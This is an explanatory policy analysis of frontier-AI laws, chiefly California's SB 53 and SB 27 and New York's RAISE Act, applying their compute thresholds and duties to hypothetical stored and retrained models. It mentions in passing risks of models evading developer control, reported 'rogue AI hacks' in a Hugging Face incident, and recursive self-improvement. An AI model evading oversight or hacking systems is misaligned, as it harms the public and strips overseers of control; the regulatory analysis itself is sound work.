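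In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove as dangerous. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, returned in 2025 with SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), late amendments removed a requirement for independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and excluded models below the compute threshold. The law Newsom signed therefore covers small, dangerous models no better than the bill he vetoed.

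The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. The definition has no starting date, so it includes Model A.

Under SB 53, a "frontier developer" is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. One past training run is enough, and nothing in the definition ends this status if the company withdraws the model, stops training new ones or deletes the weights. A company that merely kept old weights could argue that it was exempt from the 2023 executive order, but it cannot make that argument under SB 53.

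A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers have most of the duties, and only they face civil penalties. Unlike the basic status of frontier developer, the status of large developer can lapse. If Model A's developer earned $600 million in 2025 and, after withdrawing the model, $300 million in 2026, it would be a large frontier developer throughout 2026, while the model is in storage, and an ordinary frontier developer in 2027, when the model returns.

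The compute count under section 22757.11(i)(2) is cumulative and includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The section makes no exception for time in storage, so Model B passes the threshold during its second round and ends at 1.1×10^26 FLOP.

Model B's developer may become a frontier developer earlier than that. The definition includes anyone who has started training a model and "intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. If the developer planned both rounds from the start, it has been a frontier developer since the law took effect. If it decided on the second round only in 2027, it became one when that round began. An outsider could not easily tell which was true.

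### Storage as a source of risk

SB 53 mentions storage in its definition of "catastrophic risk". The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

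SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from storing a frontier model. A stored model can't cause harm until someone runs it, so the main danger from storage is theft. The definition does not create a duty by itself, but the law requires a large developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" for managing catastrophic risks from its frontier models. A framework that ignored archived models would therefore be incomplete.

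The framework must also describe how the developer protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorized changes or transfers. This phrase could mean weights that the developer has not given out, or the weights of models that it has not released. Model A was on sale for most of 2025, but customers used it as a service and never received the file, so only the first meaning covers its weights. The first meaning is more plausible, because under the second a developer could leave weight security out of its framework as soon as a model went on sale, even though theft would be just as harmful then.

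Model B's stored file falls outside this requirement for a different reason. SB 53 defines a "model weight" as a number in a frontier model, and Model B does not become one until its second round of training. The law's whistleblower provisions apply more widely, to general-purpose models of any size. If Model B's developer is a frontier developer, an employee responsible for assessing or managing serious safety risks could report that poor storage of Model B created a catastrophic risk, and the company could not lawfully retaliate.

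SB 53 requires less reporting of stolen weights than SB 1047 would have. SB 1047 would have required developers to report a theft of weights within 72 hours if it increased the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, unauthorized access to weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If someone copied Model A from its archive in 2026 but had not yet used it, the developer would not have to tell the state under that provision.

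SB 53's rules on internal use apply to old and unreleased models only if the developer runs them. A large developer must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. If the developer withdrew a model from the market but kept using it on its own code, its frontier AI framework would have to cover the catastrophic risks from that use, and its summaries would have to include any assessment of them.

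### Does a restored model need a transparency report?

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report includes the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators.

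Restoring Model A is a deployment, because SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, whether or not the model has been available before. But the report is due only if the model is new or substantially modified, and Model A seems to be neither. It has existed since 2024 and was on the market in 2025. Since the statute contrasts a "new" model with an "existing" one, a model that returns unchanged is most naturally an existing one.

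Restoring Model A unchanged probably requires no transparency report under SB 53, though one could argue that "new" should mean new since the law took effect. Model A first came out in January 2025, so its developer has never had to publish a report on it under the act, and the public might learn no more about it in 2027 than the developer chose to disclose in 2025. The act also directs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. That instruction helps with an unclear word, but it would be a stretch to call a two-year-old model new because the law is newer.

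The answer would probably be different if the developer trained the model further with 4×10^25 FLOP, though adding new safety filters might not matter much. Under SB 53, a large developer's own framework defines when a model is "substantially modified enough to require" a report, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). SB 1047 and the EU guidelines instead set a limit in operations or as a percentage.

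A large frontier developer therefore makes the first decision about whether its own model has been "substantially modified". It has to publish its method and follow it, and the Attorney General can sue if it doesn't. A court could also decide that its definition was too narrow to satisfy the statute. A smaller frontier developer doesn't need a framework, so it would have to apply the statute's wording directly, and it would face no civil penalty under SB 53 for getting the answer wrong.

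Even without a report, the developer has duties when Model A returns. A large developer's framework must cover the model, including the review of risk assessments before deployment. A developer of any size must report critical safety incidents involving the model, generally within 15 days, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from the model.

### Is a duty based on past training retroactive?

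Model A's developer finished training the model a year before SB 53 took effect, when training a model of this size did not make a company a frontier developer. The developer might argue that the law now applies retroactively to its decision to train the model.

American courts presume that a new law is not retroactive unless the legislature clearly provides otherwise. The leading federal case is *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994). Landgraf had sued her former employer over sexual harassment, and while her appeal was pending, Congress passed a law that allowed damages in such cases. The Supreme Court refused to apply the new law to her case. The Court said a law has retroactive effect if it takes away rights that a party had when it acted, increases liability for past conduct, or would "impose new duties with respect to transactions already completed". Applying a law to a case that involves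 earlier events does not by itself make the law retroactive.

*Landgraf* concerns federal laws, but California has a similar presumption against retroactivity for state laws. The state's Civil Code provides that no part of it is retroactive "unless expressly so declared", and in *Evangelatos v. Superior Court* (1988) the California Supreme Court applied the presumption to state laws generally. A year later, in *Kizer v. Hanna*, the court let the state recover medical benefits from the estate of a person who died after a new law took effect, even though the state had paid some of the benefits before then. It held that a law is not retroactive just because some of the facts it depends on are older than the law.

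SB 53 has no clause making it retroactive, so the presumption against retroactivity applies. It would prevent the Attorney General from seeking a penalty for the developer's release of Model A in January 2025 without a transparency report. But the duties to publish a framework in 2026, secure weights that the company still holds and report an incident in 2027 all concern conduct after the law took effect. The 2024 training run only determines who has these duties, much as the earlier payments in *Kizer* only determined how much the estate owed.

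A later federal case gives the developer a better argument. *Vartelas v. Holder* (2012) concerned a 1996 law that made it harder for lawful permanent residents with certain convictions to re-enter the country after a short trip. The US Supreme Court held that applying the law to a man who had pleaded guilty in 1994 was retroactive, even though he took his trip after the law passed. So a law can be retroactive even if a present act triggers it. But the Court distinguished laws that address dangers arising after their enactment, such as a ban on gun possession by people a court has previously found mentally ill. Holding or running a powerful model today is closer to that example.

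The objection would be strongest for a company that trained a frontier model in 2024, deleted every copy and left the business. It would still be a frontier developer under SB 53, solely because of that training run. But it would have almost nothing to do to comply, because most of the duties concern models that a company holds, uses or deploys.

### A buyer of the weights

A company that buys Model A's weights and runs them unchanged is not a frontier developer, because it has not trained the model. It doesn't need a framework or a transparency report, and it doesn't have to report incidents. The 2023 executive order also didn't cover the buyer, for much the same reason.

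The seller remains a frontier developer after the sale. Giving a customer the file is a deployment, since the definition includes making a model available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The seller would have to publish a transparency report when first selling the finished Model B, but probably not when selling an unchanged Model A. If the buyer instead acquires the company that trained Model A and keeps it as a subsidiary, that company is still a frontier developer. The new parent's revenue counts toward the $500 million threshold, so the purchase could make the subsidiary a large frontier developer.

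The position is less certain if the buyer trains the model further. Suppose it buys Model B's original file and adds 5×10^25 FLOP itself. The cumulative count includes the original run, so the result is a frontier model with 1.1×10^26 FLOP. But a frontier developer is someone who trained such a model and for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold. There are two ways to read this:

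- **Only the company's own compute counts.** The seller used 6×10^25 FLOP and the buyer 5×10^25, so the result is a frontier model without a frontier developer.
- **The cumulative count applies to the developer too.** The buyer inherits the original 6×10^25 FLOP and becomes a frontier developer when it begins a round that it intends to take past the threshold.

The first reading is closer to the words "the person has used". The second avoids an obvious gap and fits the provision that counts changes to "a preceding foundation model", which could be another company's. But under the second reading, anyone who fine-tuned Model A even slightly would become a frontier developer, because Model A is already above 10^26 operations. The legislature said in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, which favours the first reading.

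### Model A and Model B under SB 53

The table assumes that each developer has trained no other frontier model, keeps its weights and does all the training itself.

| Time | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| In storage, 2026 | A frontier model, and its owner is a frontier developer | Not a frontier model; its owner is a frontier developer only if it already intended to pass 10^26 |
| Further training, 2027 | None | Becomes a frontier model when the second round is about 80 percent complete |
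| Release in 2027 | Probably no transparency report, because the model is neither new nor modified | Transparency report due, because this is a new frontier model |

If Model B's developer released the original 6×10^25 FLOP version instead, SB 53 would not require a report on it. The EU's systemic-risk duties would still apply if the developer released that version in the EU.

### Enforcement and guidance in 2026

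The first public dispute over SB 53 was about the wording of a developer's own framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex in February without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. A dispute over whether a restored model was "substantially modified" could also be about wording, because that standard is in the developer's framework too.

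In September the Midas Project made a second allegation, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised for its Astra models, including assessments of loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

California's investigation began with an incident involving OpenAI's models and the AI company Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a formal investigation that began in August and a subpoena to OpenAI in late September. The Attorney General sued in November. The office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Pho's *California's first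 AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the hack and that Wiener considers this a mistake. None of these cases concerned a stored or restored model.

Official guidance has mostly covered procedure. The Office of Emergency Services' page for the law, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, links to a portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries, but does not explain when a model is "new" or "substantially modified". According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), California still has to decide, among other things, which companies the law should cover as it implements SB 53. The report also notes that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

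By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change SB 53's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that only the legislature can adopt a change, because the final law dropped a plan to let the Attorney General rewrite the definitions. The department could recommend excluding old models, since SB 53 requires it to aim for definitions that cover models "at the frontier" and developers "who are themselves at the frontier". A model trained in 2024 is unlikely to meet that description in 2027. If the legislature rewrote the definitions on that basis, Model A's developer could lose its status as a frontier developer while still holding the same weights.

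The law may also become stricter. On 18 November, the Governor of California announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). On 7 December, legislators introduced several bills, including AB 1 and SB 27. Mowshowitz (*RTFB*, 2026) expects AB 1 to bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been. SB 27 would make developers wait before using new models for AI research.

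## New York's RAISE Act and capable models trained below the threshold

New York's law on frontier AI developers, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, as California's SB 53 does. The version the legislature passed in 2025 also covered some much smaller models trained on the outputs of a model above the threshold. This kind of training is called distillation, and the larger model is called the teacher and the smaller one the student.

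New York removed the distillation clause in 2026. That December, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released since January took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. A law with that threshold can therefore fail to cover leading models as well as models distilled from them.

### The distillation clause as passed in 2025

Under the 2025 text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a model could become a "frontier model" in two ways:

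- **Training** with more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost of more than $100 million.
- **Distillation** from a model of the first kind, at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

"Compute cost" meant the cost of the final training run at average published US cloud prices when training began. It left out earlier experiments and, on a natural reading, the cost of running the teacher model to generate training data.

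Suppose a company uses 5×10^24 FLOP to train a student model on Model A's outputs. At the chip speed and transaction price assumed earlier, the run costs about $10 million. The student is a frontier model because its teacher was Model A, even though its own training used only a twentieth of the threshold compute. It would not have been one if the company had trained it only on ordinary web text. Before deploying the student, a large developer would have had to write and publish a safety protocol, record its tests and put safeguards in place.

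The clause covered only "supervised" techniques that produced a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the teacher's, so it would not have covered a student that learned one narrow skill from Model A. It also did not cover models distilled from a student, because the teacher had to be a frontier model of the first kind.

The duties also applied only to a "large developer", defined as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. A start-up that spent only $10 million, all of it on distilling Model A, would have owned a frontier model but had no duties. In practice the clause would mostly have applied to large companies making cheaper versions of their own models.

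### If the teacher is a stored legacy model

The 2025 text set no earliest date for the teacher's training and did not require the teacher to be in use. So Model A would have counted as a teacher while in storage, and a student trained in 2027 would have been a frontier model because of a training run that ended in 2024. The developer would not have needed to restore Model A, because the definition covered training on "the output of a larger artificial intelligence model", which includes saved text that Model A generated in 2025.

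If the developer loaded Model A privately to generate more data, that might have counted as deploying it. The 2025 text defined "deploy" to include using a frontier model, with an exception for training or developing "the frontier model". The exception most naturally covers work on Model A, not on a student model. The developer might then have needed a safety protocol for Model A before using it as a teacher, even if no customer ever had access to it.

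An older teacher model also makes the capability condition easier to meet. Few small models could match Model A in 2024, but with better training methods many might by 2027, and a student could surpass its teacher. Read literally, "similar or equivalent" might exclude a student much better than Model A, which would be a strange result for a safety law.

Evidence is the harder problem, because the student's developer needed to know the teacher's training compute and its cost to tell whether the clause applied. The developer of Model A has those figures, but another company that had bought access to Model A probably would not.

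The other US rules leave open what happens when a developer transfers full intellectual property rights in a frontier model and keeps none. Under the 2025 text, the recipient became the large developer and took on the duties. A company that bought all rights to Model A would have been covered even if it had never trained a model, but a company that bought only a copy of the weights would not.

### The law that takes effect in 2027

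Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended act dropped the distillation clause and the $100 million cost condition, and replaced the spending test for developers with California's revenue test of more than $500 million a year. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the 2025 article and replaces it with a new one. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

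According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, differences between the New York and California bills had raised concerns about a patchwork of rules for companies that operate nationally, and the governor's amendments narrowed those differences. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

New York's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer now match those in SB 53, including the cumulative count of training compute, so most of the results for Model A and Model B are the same under both laws. Restoring Model A unchanged probably requires no transparency report, but releasing the finished Model B requires one. New York's act does differ in a few ways that matter for a stored model.

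The RAISE Act applies only to frontier models that are "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in New York. Model A is in an archive on 1 January 2027. If its developer trained it in another state, the act seems not to cover it until it returns to the market in March. If the developer trained it in New York, the state could argue that the model was "developed" there, and the developer could reply that nobody is developing it now.

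Another is a filing duty. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement listing its owners, offices and contacts. It must also pay a share of the supervising office's costs. The filing duty applies to old models too. If Model A's developer had revenue above $500 million in 2026, it would need a statement before restoring the model, even though it probably wouldn't need a transparency report.

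The developer must renew the statement whenever ownership of the frontier model changes. A sale of stored weights could therefore lead to a new filing, although the act does not require the seller to name the buyer.

The final act is weaker on theft than the 2025 text, which would have required a report within 72 hours if someone stole the weights in a way that showed an increased risk of critical harm. The final act keeps the deadline but, like SB 53, covers unauthorized access to weights only if it results in death or injury.

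The new supervising office, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, can adopt rules to implement the act. It could use that power to specify whether a restored model is "new". From 2028 it must also publish an annual report that includes any changes it recommends to the law.

### Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have had to guess which models exceed 10^26 operations. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic published its pretraining loss over time in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before post-training. Kaplan's fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish commented on the company's training compute the same day.

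McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute it takes to train Claude. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he put most of the Claude models released in 2026 below 10^26 FLOP, some of them well below. They included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capability. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports his clarification that the figure includes post-training. A cumulative count would therefore not bring these models over the threshold.

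McCandlish did not identify the models or give a training-compute total for any of them, and "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the statement is consistent with the largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably Claude Opus 5.5, being above 10^26 FLOP. He guesses that several earlier Opus models are below that level. He bases these estimates on prices and published charts.

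It is also unclear whether the figure includes compute spent on other models that helped with the training. Nesov suggests that one of the Opus models may have been partly distilled from Mythos 5. If so, that model's own total would leave out most of the computation it depended on. Kaplan's loss curve cannot resolve this, because loss depends on training data and methods as well as compute.

The transparency reports, safety frameworks and incident reports required by California and New York all concern frontier models. A general-purpose model below the threshold is not a frontier model, even if another model makes its developer a large frontier developer. The duties therefore exclude most of the Claude models released in 2026 but cover Model A, which dates from 2024 and is probably much less capable. McCandlish argued that relying on the compute threshold alone had also left the Hugging Face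 incident outside regulation.

### What a count of one model's own training misses

Efficient training is the most general reason a capable model can have a low compute count. On the nine-month trend described earlier, a capability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023, when President Biden signed his executive order, would take about 5×10^24 in December 2026. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expects AI systems that do algorithmic research to speed up that progress.

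Distilled models have low training-compute totals because much of the compute-intensive learning took place when the teacher model was trained. The student model's developer does a shorter training run on better data, and the compute used to train the teacher is included only in the teacher's total.

Merging combines the weights of existing models and can require almost no new training. Suppose a developer merges two stored models, each trained with 6×10^25 FLOP. Under the EU guidelines, the merged model's training compute includes both figures. The California and New York laws count changes to "a preceding foundation model", in the singular, and do not specify how to treat two. If only one parent counts, the merged model's total is about 6×10^25 FLOP, and it is not a frontier model under those laws.

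### One distilled model under four counting rules

The choice of counting rule can change a distilled model's total by a factor of about 100. Suppose a developer trains a student with 20 billion parameters on about 8.3 trillion tokens, which takes 10^24 FLOP. Model A generated 2 trillion of those tokens, using 4×10^24 FLOP, and neither the data nor Model A's weights are public.

| Counting rule | What counts | Result | Over the threshold? |
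|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the final RAISE Act | The student's own training | 10^24 FLOP | No, 1 percent of 10^26 |
| EU guidelines | Own training and generating the unpublished data | 5×10^24 FLOP | No, half of 10^25 |
| 2025 US export rule, now repealed | Own training, generating the data and training Model A | 1.07×10^26 FLOP | Yes |
| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | Whether the teacher is a frontier model, and the cost of the student's run | About $2 million | No, below $5 million |

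Under the EU rule, the student would have been presumed to have systemic risk if Model A had generated more than 4.5 trillion of the tokens, because the total compute would then have exceeded 10^25 FLOP.

The student model in the last row does not qualify under New York's clause, even though the state wrote that clause for distilled models, because training the student costs less than the $5 million minimum. At the transaction price, a run reaches $5 million at about 2.6×10^24 FLOP, and chips would have to cost more than $7 an hour for this student to qualify. A lower minimum would cover this student, but it would also cover many small models that pose little risk.

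Adding the teacher's compute makes sense because some of the student's ability came from that training. It also covers models that an ordinary threshold could reach only by covering thousands of others. However, the total counts the teacher's compute regardless of how much the student learned from it, so a weak student of Model A gets nearly the same figure as an excellent one. The export rule's 10 percent test partly addressed this problem.

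The figure is even less informative when the teacher is an older model. By March 2027, a developer might match Model A with about 1.3×10^25 FLOP. A student of that newer model would total less than 2×10^25 FLOP, including the teacher's compute, while an equally good student of Model A would total over 10^26. If the teacher was one of the Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, neither New York's original clause nor any similar rule would have treated it as a frontier model.

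### A lower threshold: Anthropic's 10^25 proposal

The simplest response is to lower the number. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for legislation published in June, recommends covering developers that meet two conditions:

- They develop models that require more than 10^25 FLOP of training.
- They earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

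According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, being covered would mean that governments could block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, and that penalties would rise with a company's global revenue and repeated violations.

Anthropic had supported SB 53 with its higher threshold, which it called a starting point. Because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than most of its competitors, McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect it more than them, and considers that reasonable. This expectation makes it harder to dismiss the proposal as an attempt to burden rivals, though a large company can also afford compliance more easily.

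In October, a draft bill based on the framework leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes a response from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who said that policymakers had wanted to see the framework written as a bill and that Anthropic had sent the draft to a few offices in Congress. Mowshowitz objects to the bill's terms and to Anthropic's decision to circulate it.

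David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the bill's reach. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his view that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his 30 November argument that compliance has fixed costs, which large laboratories can absorb more easily than small developers, and that 10^25 FLOP is about one hundredth of the 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models.

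McCandlish's statement, four days later, weakens the second point. For most Claude models released in 2026, training compute is within a factor of ten of the proposed threshold. Sacks's figure may fit the next generation better. Nesov guesses that Anthropic will use about 1.5×10^27 FLOP for a training run it has postponed until January 2027.

His point about cost is stronger. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $19 million at the prices used here, which many start-ups can afford. The framework's revenue and spending test would exempt most of them for now. But Sacks said "eventually", and a successful start-up could pass $500 million in revenue while its models were still well behind the leading ones.

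The stored models added by a lower threshold would mainly be old ones. Model B's first version, at 6×10^25 FLOP, would be above the lower threshold throughout its time in storage. Erben and colleagues' study for the European Commission recommended raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 partly for this reason. Anthropic wants American law to lower its threshold because new models need less compute. Both concerns are legitimate, but no single threshold can address both. On the nine-month trend, a tenfold cut would offset only about two and a half years of progress.

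### Capability tests, and South Korea's extra conditions

A rule based on capability would cover a dangerous model however its developer made it. Anthropic's framework suggests that such a threshold may make sense later, as the compute needed for dangerous models falls. McCandlish also wants regulation to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. This approach suits stored models because a regulator could test them before the developer restored them.

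The main objection is that good tests are becoming harder to produce. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November update from the testing organization METR, reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A test that can no longer distinguish between strong models is a poor basis for a legal duty. An old model might be easier to classify because testers have had longer to study it, but new tools could still reveal abilities that the original tests missed.

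Pretraining loss is another possible measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. One is that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Loss would also be hard to use for archived models, because a regulator would need the version saved before post-training and a developer might have kept only the finished model.

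South Korea combines compute with a judgement about the model. Under the enforcement decree of its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, the safety duties for high-performance AI apply only if a system meets all of these conditions:

- Its cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 FLOP.
- It uses the most advanced AI technology.
- Its risks could have a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights.

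The extra conditions would probably exclude Model A when it returns in March 2027, because a model from 2024 is unlikely to count as the most advanced technology. These conditions are a sensible way to exempt old models without choosing a cut-off date. The finished Model B would meet the compute condition, so whether the Act covered it would depend on how it compared with other models in 2027.

But the conditions can only exclude models from the rule. A system trained with 9×10^25 FLOP falls outside the rule, however advanced or dangerous it is, as do most of the Claude models released in 2026. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission can add a model below the EU's threshold by designating it.

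### Thresholds based on the developer

A rule can also depend on a company's revenue or spending. Regulators can check these figures in audited accounts, and better training methods do not make a threshold based on them obsolete. If the law covered all of a large developer's general-purpose models, it would include distilled, merged and efficiently trained models without anyone counting training operations. It would also cover stored models of any size for as long as the company remained large.

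Revenue can be a poor guide to who holds a dangerous model. A small company could buy Model A's weights, restore them and stay far below $500 million in revenue. The original developer could also stop being a large developer after one year of lower revenue, and would then lose most of its duties in New York. The 2025 RAISE Act's test was more stable because it used total past spending on frontier models, which never falls.

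Existing laws and proposals mostly combine a developer test with a compute test. In California and New York, any company that meets the compute test must publish transparency reports and report serious incidents, and those that also meet the revenue test have further duties, such as the safety framework. Anthropic's proposal would impose duties only on companies that meet both tests. This protects small firms, but a company that fails either test would have no duties, whatever models it holds. The proposal also uses the present tense, covering companies that "develop" models above 10^25 FLOP. If Model A's owner had stopped training and only sold access to the restored model, it could argue that it no longer develops anything, even with revenue well above the limit.

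## California's SB 27: a waiting period counted from the last change to the weights

State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, in California on 7 December 2026. Under the bill, the largest AI developers would have to wait a set time after a model's weights last changed before using it for their own AI research. The bill would therefore treat an old model more leniently than a new one, and time in storage would count toward the wait.

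The bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build the next ones. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Attorney General Rob Bonta supports the bill and that the legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027.

### What a developer could do during the wait

In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe two limits that would start on 1 April 2027: the waiting period, which they call a deployment lag, and a cap on the share of computing power that goes to research. They write for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, and they have advised one of the bill's sponsors, the Secure AI Project.

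During the wait, a developer could train the model, evaluate it, serve it to customers and use it for safety and security work. It could not use the model inside the company to automate frontier AI research, or use its output to materially improve the design or training of frontier AI. Because the wait would not delay a release, Model B's developer could sell access as soon as training ended, and a start-up could use the model for AI research months before the developer could. Lifland and colleagues worry that the results of such outside research would reach the developer.

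The bill defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. Model A and both versions of Model B are well above that. (AB 1, introduced the same day, would lower SB 53's own threshold to 10^25, according to Mowshowitz.)

The limits apply only to a "very large frontier developer", which must meet two conditions:

- It has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP.
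- It spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the last 12 months, counting computing and staff pay.

A company that has met the first condition meets it permanently, but it can stop meeting the second if its spending falls. Training Model A cost an estimated $196 million, about a fifth of the spending threshold. If its developer stopped doing research and only sold old models, the bill would stop covering it within a year. The bill would not cover a buyer that had never trained a large model.

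Three numbers in SB 27 are still blank: the length of the wait, the percentage for the cap, and the percentage of worldwide revenue used to set the maximum fine. The maximum fine would be the greater of $1 million or that percentage of revenue, for each violation on each day.

From July 2027, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services could add other limits. It could, for example, delay the internal use of models that automate AI research, but only after making findings and considering less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

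### Model A and Model B with a six-month wait

Suppose, only to produce dates, that the legislature chooses a six-month waiting period. Suppose also that the bill covers both developers and that Model B's second round of training starts on 1 April 2027. On 20,000 chips, at the speed assumed earlier for Model A, that round takes about two and a half months.

| Version | Weights last changed | Wait ends | Research use inside the company |
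|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, restored unchanged | December 2024 | June 2025 | No restriction |
| Model A, fine-tuned just before its return | March 2027 | September 2027 | Not from April to September 2027 |
| Model B, original file | 2025 | June 2026 at the latest | No restriction |
| Model B after its second round | Mid-June 2027 | Mid-December 2027 | Not until mid-December 2027 |

The length of the wait hardly matters for an unchanged Model A, because even a two-year wait would have ended in December 2026, while the model was in storage. The second row assumes that a change made before the bill's start date counts. This seems likely because the bill restricts how a developer uses the model now.

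Model B's developer might want to use the original file for research while it trains a copy. It can do so if each saved version has its own date. If all versions count as one model, training the copy would restart the waiting period for the original too. Separate dates make more sense, because the original file hasn't changed and is no more capable than before.

Separate dates would also give developers a reason to save frozen versions regularly. A developer that froze a copy of its best model every month would always have a version between six and seven months old to use for research.

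Whether time in storage should count depends on what the wait is for. If the aim is to slow research down, it should count, because an old model is usually weaker than a new one and speeds up research less. If the wait is also meant to give people time to learn how a model behaves, time in storage helps very little. The bill would leave the developer as free to use Model B's original version as Model A. Customers used Model A for most of a year, but nobody outside the company has used Model B's original version, and possibly nobody inside has tested it since 2025.

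### Which edits restart the clock

Lifland and colleagues think the waiting period is mostly well defined but somewhat vague, and that it might need to be more specific to be enforceable. For example, copying a stored model's file or loading it onto new chips does not change the weights, but fine-tuning does, so on a literal reading even an hour of fine-tuning would start a new waiting period.

That would be much stricter than the EU's one-third rule or SB 53's test of substantial modification. It would be simple to apply, and it would cover small amounts of training, which can sometimes improve a model a great deal. But it would delay the use of repaired models. Suppose Model A's developer finds in May 2027 that the model often leaves errors out of its research reports, and fine-tunes it to correct this. The developer could keep using the faulty version for research but would have to wait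 until November to use the repaired one.

Some changes to a model might escape a rule read literally. Developers often fine-tune a model by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while the original weights stay fixed. This changes the model's behavior but not the original file. The sensible answer is to treat the adapter as part of the model's weights. Better prompts and new tools can also make an old model more useful for research, but they don't change the weights under any interpretation.

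Compression raises the opposite problem. Storing each of Model A's weights in half a byte instead of two bytes changes nearly all of them, but this teaches the model nothing and usually makes it slightly worse. A literal reading of the rule would impose a six-month wait on the compressed copy. The wait would serve no purpose, and the final text could exempt compressed copies.

Merging two models produces new weights and sometimes a better model than either parent. The natural starting date for the waiting period is the day of the merger, even if both parents have been in storage for years. A developer could argue for the later of the parents' starting dates, since merging involves no training, but that would let it use a new and untested model immediately.

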